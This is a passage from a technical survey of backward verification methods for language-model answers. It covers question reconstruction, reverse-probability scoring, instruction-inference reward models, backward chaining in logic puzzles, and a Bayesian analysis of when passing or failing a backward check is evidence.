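Here Q is the original question, Qₖ is the k-th rebuilt question, and e is the embedding. The cosine is near 1 when two vectors point in almost the same direction. The method flags the answer as a likely hallucination if the average falls below a chosen threshold.

Yehuda and colleagues used K = 5 and asked who acted in a film, who wrote a book and when it was published, and what a country's capital is. The film question gives the title and year. If the model lists the wrong actors, the question reconstructed from them will probably name a different film or none.

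They compared InterrogateLLM with SelfCheckGPT, a forward method that samples more answers to the same question and prompts the model to judge whether they support the first one. The results below are given as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the "three models" column, GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2 all rebuild the question.

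| Model that answered | Task | Same model rebuilds | Three models rebuild | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3 | Books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2, 13B | Films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama 2, 13B | Books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

For the Llama models, much of the advantage came from using other models as well. When the 7B version checked its own answers, it did about as well as SelfCheckGPT on films and worse on books. Books may be harder because several titles can share an author and year, so even a correct answer may lead back to the wrong title. All the methods based on repeated sampling did well on capitals, where an answer usually points to a single country.

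A more recent test also found only a small advantage over forward methods. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared hallucination detectors on seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, coding and tool use, with InterrogateLLM as a baseline. InterrogateLLM's average AUROC was 0.71 on answers from Llama 3.2 3B and 0.72 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The closest rival that needed no training was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary. It scored 0.70 and 0.71.

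On GSM8K, InterrogateLLM scored 0.72 and 0.73, so the rebuilt questions carried some information about mathematical answers. This is compatible with RCoT's failure to explain calculation errors, because a detector can do better than chance by picking up misreadings. Solutions to hard problems may also be confused in ways that make the question difficult to recover. Deng and colleagues don't break the results down by type of error.

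### Scoring the match by probability

When the reverse score is the probability of the original question given the response, the model doesn't have to write a new question at all. If x is the question and y is a candidate response, a simple combined score is

score(y) = log P(y | x) + λ log P(x | y)

The first term is the log-probability of the response given the question, which a language model computes as it writes. The second is the reverse score, weighted by λ. Logarithms turn the product of many small word probabilities into a sum.

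The formula comes from machine translation, where researchers call the approach noisy-channel modelling. They treat a German sentence as if it were an English one garbled in transmission, and look for an English sentence that is plausible in itself and would explain the German. Bayes' rule justifies this:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) ÷ P(x)

Since P(x) is the same for every candidate translation, only P(x | y) and P(y) affect the ranking. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) combined both with the ordinary forward score. One model translated from German to English, a second scored the German sentence given each English candidate, and a third, a language model trained on English alone, scored the candidate's fluency. They reranked 50 candidates and measured the result in BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

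| Scores used | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 34.5 | 28.4 |
| Forward and reverse | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| Forward and fluency | 36.0 | 29.4 |
| All three | 37.7 | 30.5 |

Adding the reverse score to the forward score alone helped little, and for English to German it did not help at all. It became useful once the fluency score was also included. Yee and colleagues think that a fluency score by itself leads the system to choose sentences that read well but stray from the source, and that the reverse score counteracts this.

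Ordinary language models can estimate P(x | y), but they are trained to predict the next token, and a question normally comes before its answer. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name that reads text from right to left and predicts each token from those that follow it. They trained versions with two billion and seven billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, and trained ordinary left-to-right models on the same data.

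LEDOM is poor at solving problems. The larger version got 1.7% of GSM8K questions right, compared with 16.8% for its left-to-right counterpart. For checking, though, it only has to score questions that already exist. After further training on 100,000 mathematical examples, it reranked the solutions of three stronger models. The score, which Yin and colleagues call Reverse Reward, gives weight 1 − λ to the forward log-probability and λ to the reverse one:

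score(y) = (1 − λ) log P(y | x) + λ log P(x | y)

The next table gives each model's accuracy before and after reranking. The "before" figures come from greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 42.0 → 43.6% | 81.8 → 84.1% | 10.0 → 13.3% | 12.5 → 27.5% |
| QwenMath | 78.0 → 80.8% | 95.6 → 96.1% | 16.7 → 23.3% | 55.0 → 57.5% |
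| OpenMath2 | 64.0 → 65.0% | 89.8 → 91.0% | 10.0 → 16.7% | 40.0 → 40.0% |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, but the largest gains were on the smallest tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an increase from 10.0% to 16.7% means two more correct answers. The 15-point gain on AMC 2023 means six more correct answers out of 40.

Yin and colleagues compared Reverse Reward with greedy decoding and with a random choice among the candidates, but didn't report a majority vote over the same candidates or a ranking by the forward score alone. The gains therefore show that the combined score is better than no selection, but not how much of the improvement comes from the reverse part of the score. The paper also gives the number of candidates as 64 in one place and four in another.

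Yin and colleagues also used the score during generation, keeping only the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. With OpenMath2, this did slightly better than reranking finished solutions on MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC 2023. On AIME 2024, it solved two problems, one fewer than greedy decoding. They suspect that it discarded partly correct solutions too early.

The paper gives a mathematical argument that the score penalises hallucinated reasoning. It compares a correct response with a hallucinated one that has about the same forward probability, and assumes that the question is less probable given the hallucinated response. By the definition of the combined score, the hallucinated response then scores lower whenever λ is positive. The proof assumes that the reverse probability drops when reasoning is wrong, and gives no reason to expect this.

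Yin and colleagues also argue that predicting a question from its response involves less uncertainty than predicting the response from the question, because responses are usually longer and more varied. They infer that the reverse score separates right responses from wrong ones more sharply. But a question can be easy to predict from every response that repeats its facts, including the wrong ones, and the score would then hardly separate them.

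Bayes' rule shows what the reverse score contributes if both models estimate the probabilities perfectly. Replacing P(x | y) in the LEDOM score gives

score(y) = log P(y | x) − λ log P(y) + constant

The score favours responses specific to this question over those that would be likely for any question. It penalises a high P(y), which the fluency term in translation rewards. A left-to-right model could in principle calculate both terms by itself, so a reverse model adds something new only to the extent that its errors differ from the forward model's. Yin and colleagues report that the two kinds of model make different errors, but their evidence is mainly examples.

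Their best example of a lower reverse score involves an overlooked condition. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The correct total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. In the solution with the highest forward score, the download resumes where it stopped and there is a second restart, which gives 140 minutes. Reverse Reward chose a solution with the answer 160. RCoT is designed to detect the same kind of mistake, so the example doesn't show that a reverse score can detect arithmetic errors.

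### Inferring the instruction behind a response

LEDOM's approach requires access to a model's probabilities and, ideally, a specially trained reverse model. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a way to build a reward model without either. A reward model scores responses so that a developer can select the best one or train another model to produce more like it.

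FLIP gives a small language model the response alone and asks for the single instruction most likely to have produced it. The reward is the overlap in words between the inferred instruction and the real one. Precision is the share of words in the inferred instruction that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that occur in the inferred one. The reward is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

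F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One instruction asked for reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. The instruction inferred from a good response asked for a balanced analysis of the decision and had an F1 of 0.341 against the original. The instruction inferred from an off-topic response, which discussed American public opinion before and after the bombings, asked for an overview of public opinion and had an F1 of 0.318. FLIP ranked the two responses correctly, but only narrowly, because both inferred instructions shared words such as "atomic" and "reasons" with the original.

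In a test with four small models, measuring similarity by counting shared words (F1) led to an average accuracy of 37.4%, compared with 36.1% for BERTScore, which is based on embeddings. Accuracy fell to 21.0% when the model that inferred the instruction also rated the similarity. RCoT's one-step comparison failed in a similar way, so models seem to be better at rebuilding a question than at judging directly whether two versions match.

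Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on four parts of RewardBench2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They used 13 models with at most eight billion parameters and compared FLIP with three forms of direct judgement: rating each response separately, comparing responses in pairs, and choosing from the whole list. The table gives the best of these three direct methods for each kind of task.

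| Task | FLIP | Best direct judgement | FLIP, valid outputs only | Best direct judgement, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% | 61.3% | 40.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9% | 20.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Following precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

The paper's headline result is that FLIP outperforms direct judgement by 79.6%. This is a relative improvement over methods that often scored below chance, partly because ties and unreadable outputs counted as errors. Among valid outputs, FLIP has a large advantage only at recognising responses that stay on topic. It leads by one or two points on factual accuracy and mathematics, and is slightly behind on precise instructions.

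This pattern resembles RCoT's error counts. When a response answers a different request, the instruction inferred from it matches that request instead of the original. A factual error sometimes changes the inferred instruction too. For example, when a model names pandas as the animal that symbolises the United States, the inferred instruction is about China. But a wrong date in an otherwise relevant essay, or a wrong product in a calculation, may leave the inferred instruction unchanged.

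Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP reached 70.3% on the topic task but only 26.3% in mathematics, where pairwise judgement by the same models reached 36.1%. The larger models were better at assessing solutions directly, but the questions they reconstructed from those solutions were still much the same.

FLIP did help to select mathematical solutions in another experiment, which used competition problems from the MATH dataset. Choosing among 16 responses to each problem with FLIP raised accuracy from 23.7% to 27.1%. Choosing the response that shared the most words with the question gave 22.3%, so the gain depended on inferring the instruction and not on word overlap alone. As a training reward, FLIP raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 62.3% to as much as 64.9%, compared with at most 64.1% for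 direct ratings by the same small models. Wang and colleagues also tested FLIP on responses manipulated to restate their instruction.

The method does not suit every task. One-word answers contain too little information to identify an instruction. For a harmful request, the right response may be a refusal, so a close match between the original and reconstructed requests could mean that the model wrongly complied. Wang and colleagues left both kinds of task out of their evaluation.

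Reward models trained on human preferences are far more accurate. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million pairs of responses. A version with only 0.6 billion parameters scores 71.6% on the mathematics task, under slightly more lenient marking. Wang and colleagues recommend such a model when one exists for the domain, and FLIP when there are no preference data to train one.

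## How does working back from a conclusion to its premises test it?

Backward chaining takes a candidate answer, such as "Eric is blue", and searches the given facts and rules for support, without regenerating any part of the question.

### The same proof in both directions

Suppose a question gives two facts, that Eric is big and that Eric is cold, and four rules:

1. Big people are rough.
2. Rough, cold people are blue.
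3. Cold people are quiet.
4. Quiet people are kind.

Suppose the goal is to prove that Eric is blue. That isn't one of the given facts, so backward chaining searches for a rule that concludes "blue". Rule 2 does, and its two conditions, that Eric is rough and that Eric is cold, become the new goals. It is already a fact that Eric is cold. Rule 1 replaces the goal that Eric is rough with the goal that Eric is big, which is also a fact. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

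Forward chaining applies rules to the facts until it derives "Eric is blue". If it picks the right rules first, it also needs only two, but the facts don't show which rules lead to "blue", and in the worst order it needs four.

| Step | Backward | Forward, in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue needs rough and cold (rule 2) | Cold, so quiet (rule 3) |
| 2 | Rough needs big (rule 1) | Quiet, so kind (rule 4) |
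| 3 | | Big, so rough (rule 1) |
| 4 | | Rough and cold, so blue (rule 2) |

Every irrelevant rule that applies to Eric can add a step to the forward search. But the backward search can also be the slower one. Suppose a fifth rule makes kind, young people blue, and the backward search tries it first. It traces kindness back through rules 4 and 3 to the fact that Eric is cold, then finds nothing to show that he is young. It has wasted three steps, and the real proof takes two more. The forward search still needs at most four, because the new rule never applies.

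### LAMBADA

In LAMBADA, the system of Kazemi and colleagues, ordinary code controls the search and a language model carries out the individual steps. The model has four tasks, each with its own prompt:

- **Fact check:** pick the fact most relevant to the goal and judge whether it proves or contradicts the goal. If it does neither, the model tries one more fact.
- **Rule selection:** identify what each rule concludes, and pick the rules whose conclusion matches the goal.
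- **Goal decomposition:** turn the conditions of a selected rule into new goals.
- **Sign agreement:** judge whether the goal and the rule's conclusion are both positive or both negative. If rule 2 said that rough, cold people are *not* blue, meeting its conditions would disprove the claim.

The code tries shorter rules first, since they tend to have fewer conditions, and moves to the next when one fails. It drops any branch in which a goal reappears among its own conditions, so a claim cannot support itself. If no rule works, or the search reaches its maximum depth, the result is "unknown".

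Even the short proof about Eric takes ten module calls, with four fact checks and two calls to each of the other three modules. If each call were right 97% of the time, independently of the rest, all ten would be right only 74% of the time.

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with the largest version of PaLM on three sets of puzzles. ProofWriter consists of artificial facts and rules like Eric's, PrOntoQA includes many lines of reasoning that don't lead to the answer, and ParaRules contains ProofWriter problems that people reworded to sound more natural. On problems with five-step proofs, LAMBADA's accuracy was 44% higher than that of chain of thought on ProofWriter and 37% higher on PrOntoQA. On ParaRules it was 43% higher. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 72% would count as 44%.

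When Kazemi and colleagues removed the ProofWriter questions whose answer was "unknown", chain of thought became competitive with LAMBADA. But of the 50 correct chain-of-thought answers they read, all to five-step problems, only 28% had a valid proof, and in 48% the model had made up a fact or a rule. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid. Chain of thought could guess well without a valid proof because, for example, most claims containing "not" were false.

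### SymBa

LAMBADA checks each condition of a rule separately, so it can go wrong when the same person has to meet several conditions. *SymBa* (Lee and Hwang, 2024) gives the example of a rule that if someone is young and round, Charlie is cold. The facts are that Alan is young, Bob is young and Bob is round. LAMBADA may find that Alan is young and Bob is round, and accept that Charlie is cold. This conclusion does follow, but only because Bob is also young. Without that fact, both checks would still succeed, and LAMBADA would accept a conclusion that doesn't follow.

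SymBa uses a symbolic solver, a conventional logic program, to control the search. The solver starts with the claim and an empty database. Whenever it cannot prove a goal, it calls the language model, which looks in the text for a fact or rule that might help and translates it into the solver's notation. The solver checks that the statement is well formed and matches the goal, adds it to the database and tries again. In the Charlie example, the solver might first try Alan, substitute his name into the other condition, find no evidence that he is round, and go back to try Bob.

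Both abilities matter on CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships in short stories. SymBa's accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo was 84.3%. It fell to 68.3% when Lee and Hwang stopped the solver from carrying names over from one condition to the next, and to 69.8% when they stopped it from going back to try alternatives.

The next table compares methods using the same model.

| | Chain of thought | LAMBADA | SymBa |
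|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 70.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| ParaRules | 60.5% | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CLUTRR | 84.5% | 73.8% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K | 94.2% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

LAMBADA no longer has its large lead over chain of thought. The model is newer, and these versions of the logic puzzles have only two possible answers, with no "unknown". Lee and Hwang also found that LAMBADA did very badly when a proof involved negation. It scored zero on GSM8K because it can judge statements but cannot pass a calculated number back up to the original goal. SymBa can pass numbers back, but it still scored 30 points below chain of thought, which supports the view that backward chaining suits logic better than arithmetic.

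The searches also use more tokens than chain of thought. On 300 ProofWriter questions, SymBa used about four times as many, and LAMBADA used about 33 times as many.

### How much the direction matters

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, tried to isolate the effect of reasoning backward. Their system, Hypothesis-driven Backward Logical Reasoning (HBLR), has a language model assume that the conclusion is true and work back through the premises that would support it. The model translates only the sentences it can convert confidently into formal logic and leaves the rest in English. It also reviews its steps and rewrites faulty ones. They compared this with a version that kept the review but replaced the backward reasoning with an ordinary chain of thought. With GPT-4, the backward version was more accurate on all five logic datasets, by 4.0 to 8.2 points.

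Chain of thought is a weak baseline, however, because it follows a single line of reasoning and doesn't search systematically. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) compared LAMBADA with two forward searches, running all three on GPT-4o. The first, tree-of-thought, explores several lines of reasoning. The second, the paper's own LogicTree method, stores every fact it derives so that other branches can use it. When a fact meets only some of a rule's conditions, LogicTree looks for the rest among the stored facts, which is a small backward step.

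He and Roy read the proofs and counted an answer as correct only if every step that led to it was valid. The table gives this accuracy, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| | Chain of thought | LAMBADA | Tree-of-thought | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNLI | 51.3% (5.2) | 68.0% (22.9) | 69.3% (32.9) | 78.7% (45.6) |
| ParaRules | 69.0% (3.5) | 73.3% (21.2) | 75.0% (6.4) | 96.3% (9.5) |
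| PrOntoQA-OOD | 83.0% (3.8) | 93.5% (22.5) | 86.5% (23.1) | 99.0% (32.2) |
| ProofWriter | 73.5% (4.3) | 86.7% (19.6) | 91.0% (20.2) | 97.0% (23.5) |
| RobustLR | 79.6% (6.6) | 88.3% (25.6) | 89.2% (10.3) | 97.9% (13.8) |
| All questions | 72.0% (4.4) | 81.6% (21.5) | 83.1% (15.7) | 95.6% (20.3) |

LAMBADA beat chain of thought on all five datasets, but tree-of-thought did slightly better than LAMBADA on four of them, and LogicTree did much better on all five. Systematic search seems to matter more than search direction. In a sample of ProofWriter problems, LAMBADA picked relevant premises more often than tree-of-thought but made more mistakes when drawing conclusions from them. He and Roy suggest that models find forward inference easier because most of the text they learn from goes from premises to conclusions.

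He and Roy also argue that backward search inherently takes more steps. Suppose a rule requires Dave to be both blue and cold, and m rules could show that he is blue and n rules that he is cold. They count m × n combinations for a backward search to explore, compared with m + n paths for a forward search. The m × n count doesn't apply to LAMBADA, which checks each condition separately and so tries at most m + n rules at that point. LAMBADA took more steps than the two forward searches on ParaRules and RobustLR, but fewer on the other three datasets.

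Writing a chain of thought in reverse order doesn't help by itself. When Kazemi and colleagues had a model write its whole proof from the goal back to the premises, its answers were about as accurate as before, but its proofs were much worse. *Reason from Future* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in arithmetic. Its method is for solving problems rather than checking finished answers, and it alternates between backward and forward steps.

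In an example from Xu and colleagues, Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes and beats James by ten, and the problem asks how long James's run took. An ordinary chain of thought subtracted the ten minutes, as if James had won. With the method that alternates backward and forward steps, the model worked backward to find that the run time depended on James's total time, which was Jon's time plus the winning margin. The forward step then gave the correct total, 180 minutes. On GSM8K, this method raised the accuracy of a small Llama 3 model from 75.6% with chain of thought to 83.8%. When the model worked out the entire backward chain first, accuracy was only 69.8%. Xu and colleagues think long backward chains are less accurate because no forward steps supply new results along the way.

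*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives a more general reason to combine the directions. If there are b choices at every step and the shortest proof has D steps, a brute-force search from one end takes time of about b^D. Searching from both ends takes about 2b^(D/2), if the program stores its intermediate results and can detect when the two searches meet. With three choices at each step and a six-step proof, searching from both ends reduces the time from 729 to 54.

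### What a proof or a failed search shows

A completed proof shows that the claim follows from the premises. Recovering a masked condition shows only that the answer leads back to the right value, which a wrong answer may also do. But a proof is sound only if every step is valid, and in LAMBADA and HBLR a language model makes and judges those steps.

Software can do part of that job. In *Planning to Hammer* (2026), a model splits a mathematical goal into smaller lemmas, and the proof checker Rocq confirms that the goal follows from them. The goal remains only "conditionally closed" until the system proves each lemma.

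The premises need checking as well. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that tests each step in a chain of thought. If the earlier statements neither support nor contradict a step, a model looks for premises that would support it, in the context or in common sense. The system discards premises that contradict what it has already established. That filter alone would not catch an invented premise that is consistent with everything else.

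A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the model may have missed a rule. When Lee and Hwang tested SymBa, the model found about 92% of the relevant ProofWriter rules that named a particular person or thing, but only 51% of those about "someone" or "something". In the main ProofWriter test, SymBa correctly answered 97.4% of the questions for which the text contained no proof either way. When there was a proof, it correctly answered only 72.2% of the questions if the proof involved negation and 59.6% if it didn't. The 97.4% is less impressive than it looks, because a claim counted as false unless the text proved it, so finding no proof led to the right answer on those questions.

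LAMBADA's errors follow the same pattern. Its "proved" and "disproved" verdicts were mostly correct, but it sometimes returned "unknown" for claims that could be proved or disproved from the text. Rule selection was its least accurate module.

A search can also fail even when no model has made a mistake. *ReEfBench* (2026) includes a purely symbolic backward search that tests whether a model's statements follow from the premises. The search returns the same negative result whether it has tried every path or reached its time or depth limit.

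If the text said that Eric was not rough, rule 2 could not show that he was blue, but another rule still might, so LAMBADA would go on to the next rule. HBLR's published procedure instead returns "false" as soon as the current hypothesis contradicts a premise. That is valid if the conclusion requires the hypothesis, but not if the hypothesis is just one possible way of establishing the conclusion.

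When a logic program cannot confirm a step in a human-written argument, *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) treats the step as unverified and does not take the failure as evidence that the step is wrong.

A failed search can still show what is missing. If the question about Eric had not mentioned that he was cold, the search would have stopped at the goal of proving that he was. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) gives a model the task of working backward from a conclusion to name the one fact that would complete the proof.

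## When does passing a backward check show that the answer is right?

Passing a backward check is evidence for an answer only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model recovers the hidden condition from a right answer compared with how often it does so from a wrong one.

### What one recovery is worth

Let r be the rate for right answers and w the rate for wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the answer is right:

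odds after a recovery = odds before × r ÷ w

odds after a failed recovery = odds before × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − w)

When Jiang and colleagues tested FOBAR on six sets of mathematical problems, the models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right candidate answer as from a wrong one. Suppose, for example, that the rates are 0.8 and 0.4. If an answer starts with a 50% chance of being right, one recovery doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the chance to 67%. A failed recovery multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, which lowers the chance to 25%.

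The ratio of the two rates doesn't determine how much a failure lowers the chance that the answer is right. With rates of 0.4 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, a recovery would still raise that chance from 50% to 67%, but a failure would lower it only to 43%, because even right answers would usually fail.

The starting odds matter as well. The table uses rates of 0.8 and 0.4 again.

| Chance of being right before the check | After a recovery | After a failed recovery |
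|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% |

An answer that passes the check is still probably wrong if the question is hard and the model usually gets it wrong. When the question is easy, an answer that fails is still probably right, so ProCo, which rejects an answer after a single failed recovery, would reject answers with a 75% chance of being right.

Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023), in *Fill in the Blank*, applied the same formula to the opposite task. They gave a model the right answer and a question with one number missing, and asked it for the number. To test each number the model proposed, they put it in the blank and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether the completed question led to the known answer. In a trial on GSM8K, the judge accepted 75.9% of right numbers and 7.4% of wrong ones. It was thus about ten times as likely to accept a right number as a wrong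 one, so if a number has a 50% chance of being right before the check, passing raises that chance to 91%.

This judgement runs forward, from the completed question to the answer, which was much the easier direction for these models. The wrong numbers were also artificial, since each was between two and ten times the right one. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the ratio could be lower in practice. Any measured value of w needs the same caution, because it depends on the wrong answers in the sample.

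### Why three recoveries may be worth little more than one

Three independent recoveries would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, raising a 50% chance to 89%. Two recoveries and one failure would raise the same 50% chance only to 57%.

But the attempts aren't independent, because the same model makes each one from the same answer and often from the same masked question. If it misreads a sentence once, it will probably misread it again.

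In the extreme case, the answer alone determines whether the model recovers the hidden number. The model always recovers it from 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and never from the rest. A single attempt has the same two rates as before, but the second and third attempts just repeat the first result, so three recoveries leave the chance that the answer is right at 67%. In a milder case, the model recovers the hidden number 70% of the time from half the wrong answers and 10% of the time from the other half. The average is still 40%, but three recoveries raise the chance only to about 75%, because the wrong answers that pass all three attempts are mostly those with the 70% rate.

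*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) gives a similar warning about the verifiers that score groups of answers during training. It suggests that dependent errors mainly make whole groups of verdicts right or wrong together, which average error rates would not show. Its experiments don't separate this effect from differences in question difficulty.

The dependence can be very strong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured it in Fermi estimation, the task of making rough numerical estimates from general knowledge. The errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If ρ is the correlation, n attempts are worth

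n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, so 30 attempts were worth about 1.1. Recovering a hidden number is a different task, and the correlation there may be lower, especially if most failures are random slips in calculation. Repeated attempts do average out such slips. They cannot average out a misunderstanding that recurs every time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about voting: when errors tend to occur on the same cases, some error remains however large the committee.

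One remedy is to have a different model do the backward step. In the Fermi study, attempts by different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 attempts were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, which is better but still very few. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers, and that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones. The Fermi study, however, found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

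Hiding a different condition each time should also help, because the model then has to do a different calculation. In the problem about Shawn, who starts with five toys, gets two from each parent and ends up with nine, the model can recover the five by subtracting four from nine. To recover the two, it has to subtract five from nine and then divide by two. A misreading of the story could still affect both calculations.

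### Right answers that fail

A school is taking 110 children on a trip in buses with 40 seats. It needs three buses, because two would hold only 80 children. A backward check hides the 110 and gives the answer as three, but any number of children from 81 to 120 would need three buses. The model will probably multiply 3 by 40 and reply 120, so the right answer fails the check. Hiding the number of seats doesn't help, since any bus with 37 to 54 seats would give the same answer.

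A wrong answer can pass the check when the right answer fails. If a model doesn't round up and answers 2.75 buses, the backward calculation gives 2.75 × 40 = 110, and the answer passes. For this question r is close to zero and w may be high, so passing is evidence *against* the answer. The same can happen with any operation that gives the same output for different inputs, such as rounding or taking the larger of two numbers.

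A looser comparison could pass any answer for which 110 is among the values that fit. Three buses would then pass, but so would 2.75, and rejecting 2.75 requires a forward check of whether part of a bus makes sense.

Irrelevant conditions, such as Dana's Friday hours in the question about her weekend pay, cause false rejections for a different reason. When one is hidden, the model has to guess it whether it starts from the right answer or a wrong one, so right and wrong answers pass at the same rate and neither a pass nor a failure is informative. Jiang and colleagues think the check would be more accurate if redundant numbers were never hidden, but say they are difficult to identify.

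The two rates are also equal or nearly equal when the rest of the question reveals the hidden number. In one GSM8K problem, Carla has octuplets and dresses three quarters of them in purple and one quarter in blue. The task is to find the chance that a baby with a bow is in purple, given how many of the babies wear bows. If the quarter is hidden, the model can work it out from the three quarters whatever answer it has been given, so right and wrong answers both pass.

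Deb and colleagues looked for both defects in 50 reversed GSM8K problems that their strongest method had failed to solve. None had an irrelevant blank, but ten gave away the missing number. A model can solve a problem with an irrelevant blank only by luck, so such problems should be concentrated among the failures, and finding none there suggests that they are rare. Problems that give away the number should be easy, so finding ten among the failures suggests that they are fairly common in the full dataset.

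*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned existing test problems into new ones by hiding a number and supplying the answer, which also required screening out bad conditions. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote each problem in natural wording and then tried to solve it. The method discarded the result and tried again if the new problem had several possible answers or gave away the hidden number, or if the model's solution differed from that number. It produced a usable reversed problem for 93% to 100% of the originals in each of six benchmarks, so nearly every problem had at least one number suitable to hide.

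A backward check cannot use all of Zhao and colleagues' procedure. They took the original answer to be right, so they could blame a failed recovery on the reversed problem, but a check cannot assume the answer it is testing is right. It is easier to screen for questions that give away the masked number. The model can attempt the masked question without being given the answer, and if it still finds the number, recovering that number does not test the answer.

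### Wrong answers that pass

Suppose a model has to find the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The right answer is $50, because 80% of $50 is $40, but the model adds 20% of $40, or $8, to the sale price and answers $48.

The backward check hides the $40 sale price and has the model work it out from its answer of $48. If the model correctly takes 20% off $48, it gets $38.40, which doesn't match the $40 in the question, so the check exposes the error. But the model got $48 by treating the discount as a percentage of the sale price. If it repeats that mistake, it looks for a price that comes to $48 when increased by 20%, finds $40, and the wrong answer passes.

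Hiding the other number leads to the same two outcomes. A reduction from $48 to $40 is a discount of 16.7%, which would expose the error, but a model that again divides the $8 by the sale price will get 20%, and the wrong answer will pass the check.

The model is more likely to calculate correctly in the backward direction because taking a percentage off a known price is routine. Undoing a discount is harder, since the model has to identify which price the percentage refers to. The puzzle about three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69 is also easier backward, because the model only has to add the numbers. To solve it forward, the model divides 69 by three to get the middle number, 23, and can easily stop there instead of subtracting 2 to get the smallest, 21.

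The asymmetry can also make the check reject a correct answer. If the shirt costs $50 before a 20% discount and the problem asks for the sale price, the model will probably get the right answer, $40. To recover the $50, it then has to undo the discount. If it makes the same mistake as before and adds 20% to $40, it gets $48, and the check rejects the $40 answer.

A backward check therefore helps most when the reverse direction is easier than the original problem or uses different steps. It is also better at catching slips than misconceptions. A model that calculates 1,245 ÷ 15 as 85 is unlikely to make the second, compensating error needed to recover the number it started from. But a model with a misconception may apply it in both directions, so that the errors cancel, as in the shirt problem. The rate w averages over both kinds of error, so it will be higher for a model whose remaining mistakes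 are mostly misconceptions.

Hiding too much can also let wrong answers pass. Deb and colleagues tried hiding a whole phrase in 100 problems. In one, a football team played 22 games, and the hidden phrase was that it won eight more than it lost. Given the answer, 15 wins, the model filled the blank with "They won 15 games." The model could have done the same with any other number, so filling the blank this way doesn't test whether the answer is right. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model produced 22 acceptable phrases, and 14 of them were of this kind.

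### How well models solve reversed problems

The rate r is a model's accuracy on reversed problems when it starts from the right answer. Deb and colleagues measured this in 2023 by removing one number from each GSM8K question and supplying the correct answer. Accuracy was much lower than on the original questions.

| Model | Original problems | Reversed problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% |
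| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4% | 10.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.0% | 6.8% |

When a model has an r of 10.8%, a failed recovery is almost no evidence that the answer is wrong. Even if wrong answers never passed, a failure would lower the probability that the answer is right only from 50% to 47%.

These models are now old, and much of the drop came from the prompts. The first prompts left a blank in the question and gave the answer separately. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the problem before solving it, stating the answer as a fact and replacing the blank with an x, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1%. Accuracy rose to 48.7% when the model also wrote the problem as equations for an algebra program. A combination of three methods, with votes weighted by the two-rate formula, reached 65.3%, compared with 58.3% for a plain majority vote over the same attempts. The weighted vote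 was more accurate than the model was on the original problems with a single chain of thought.

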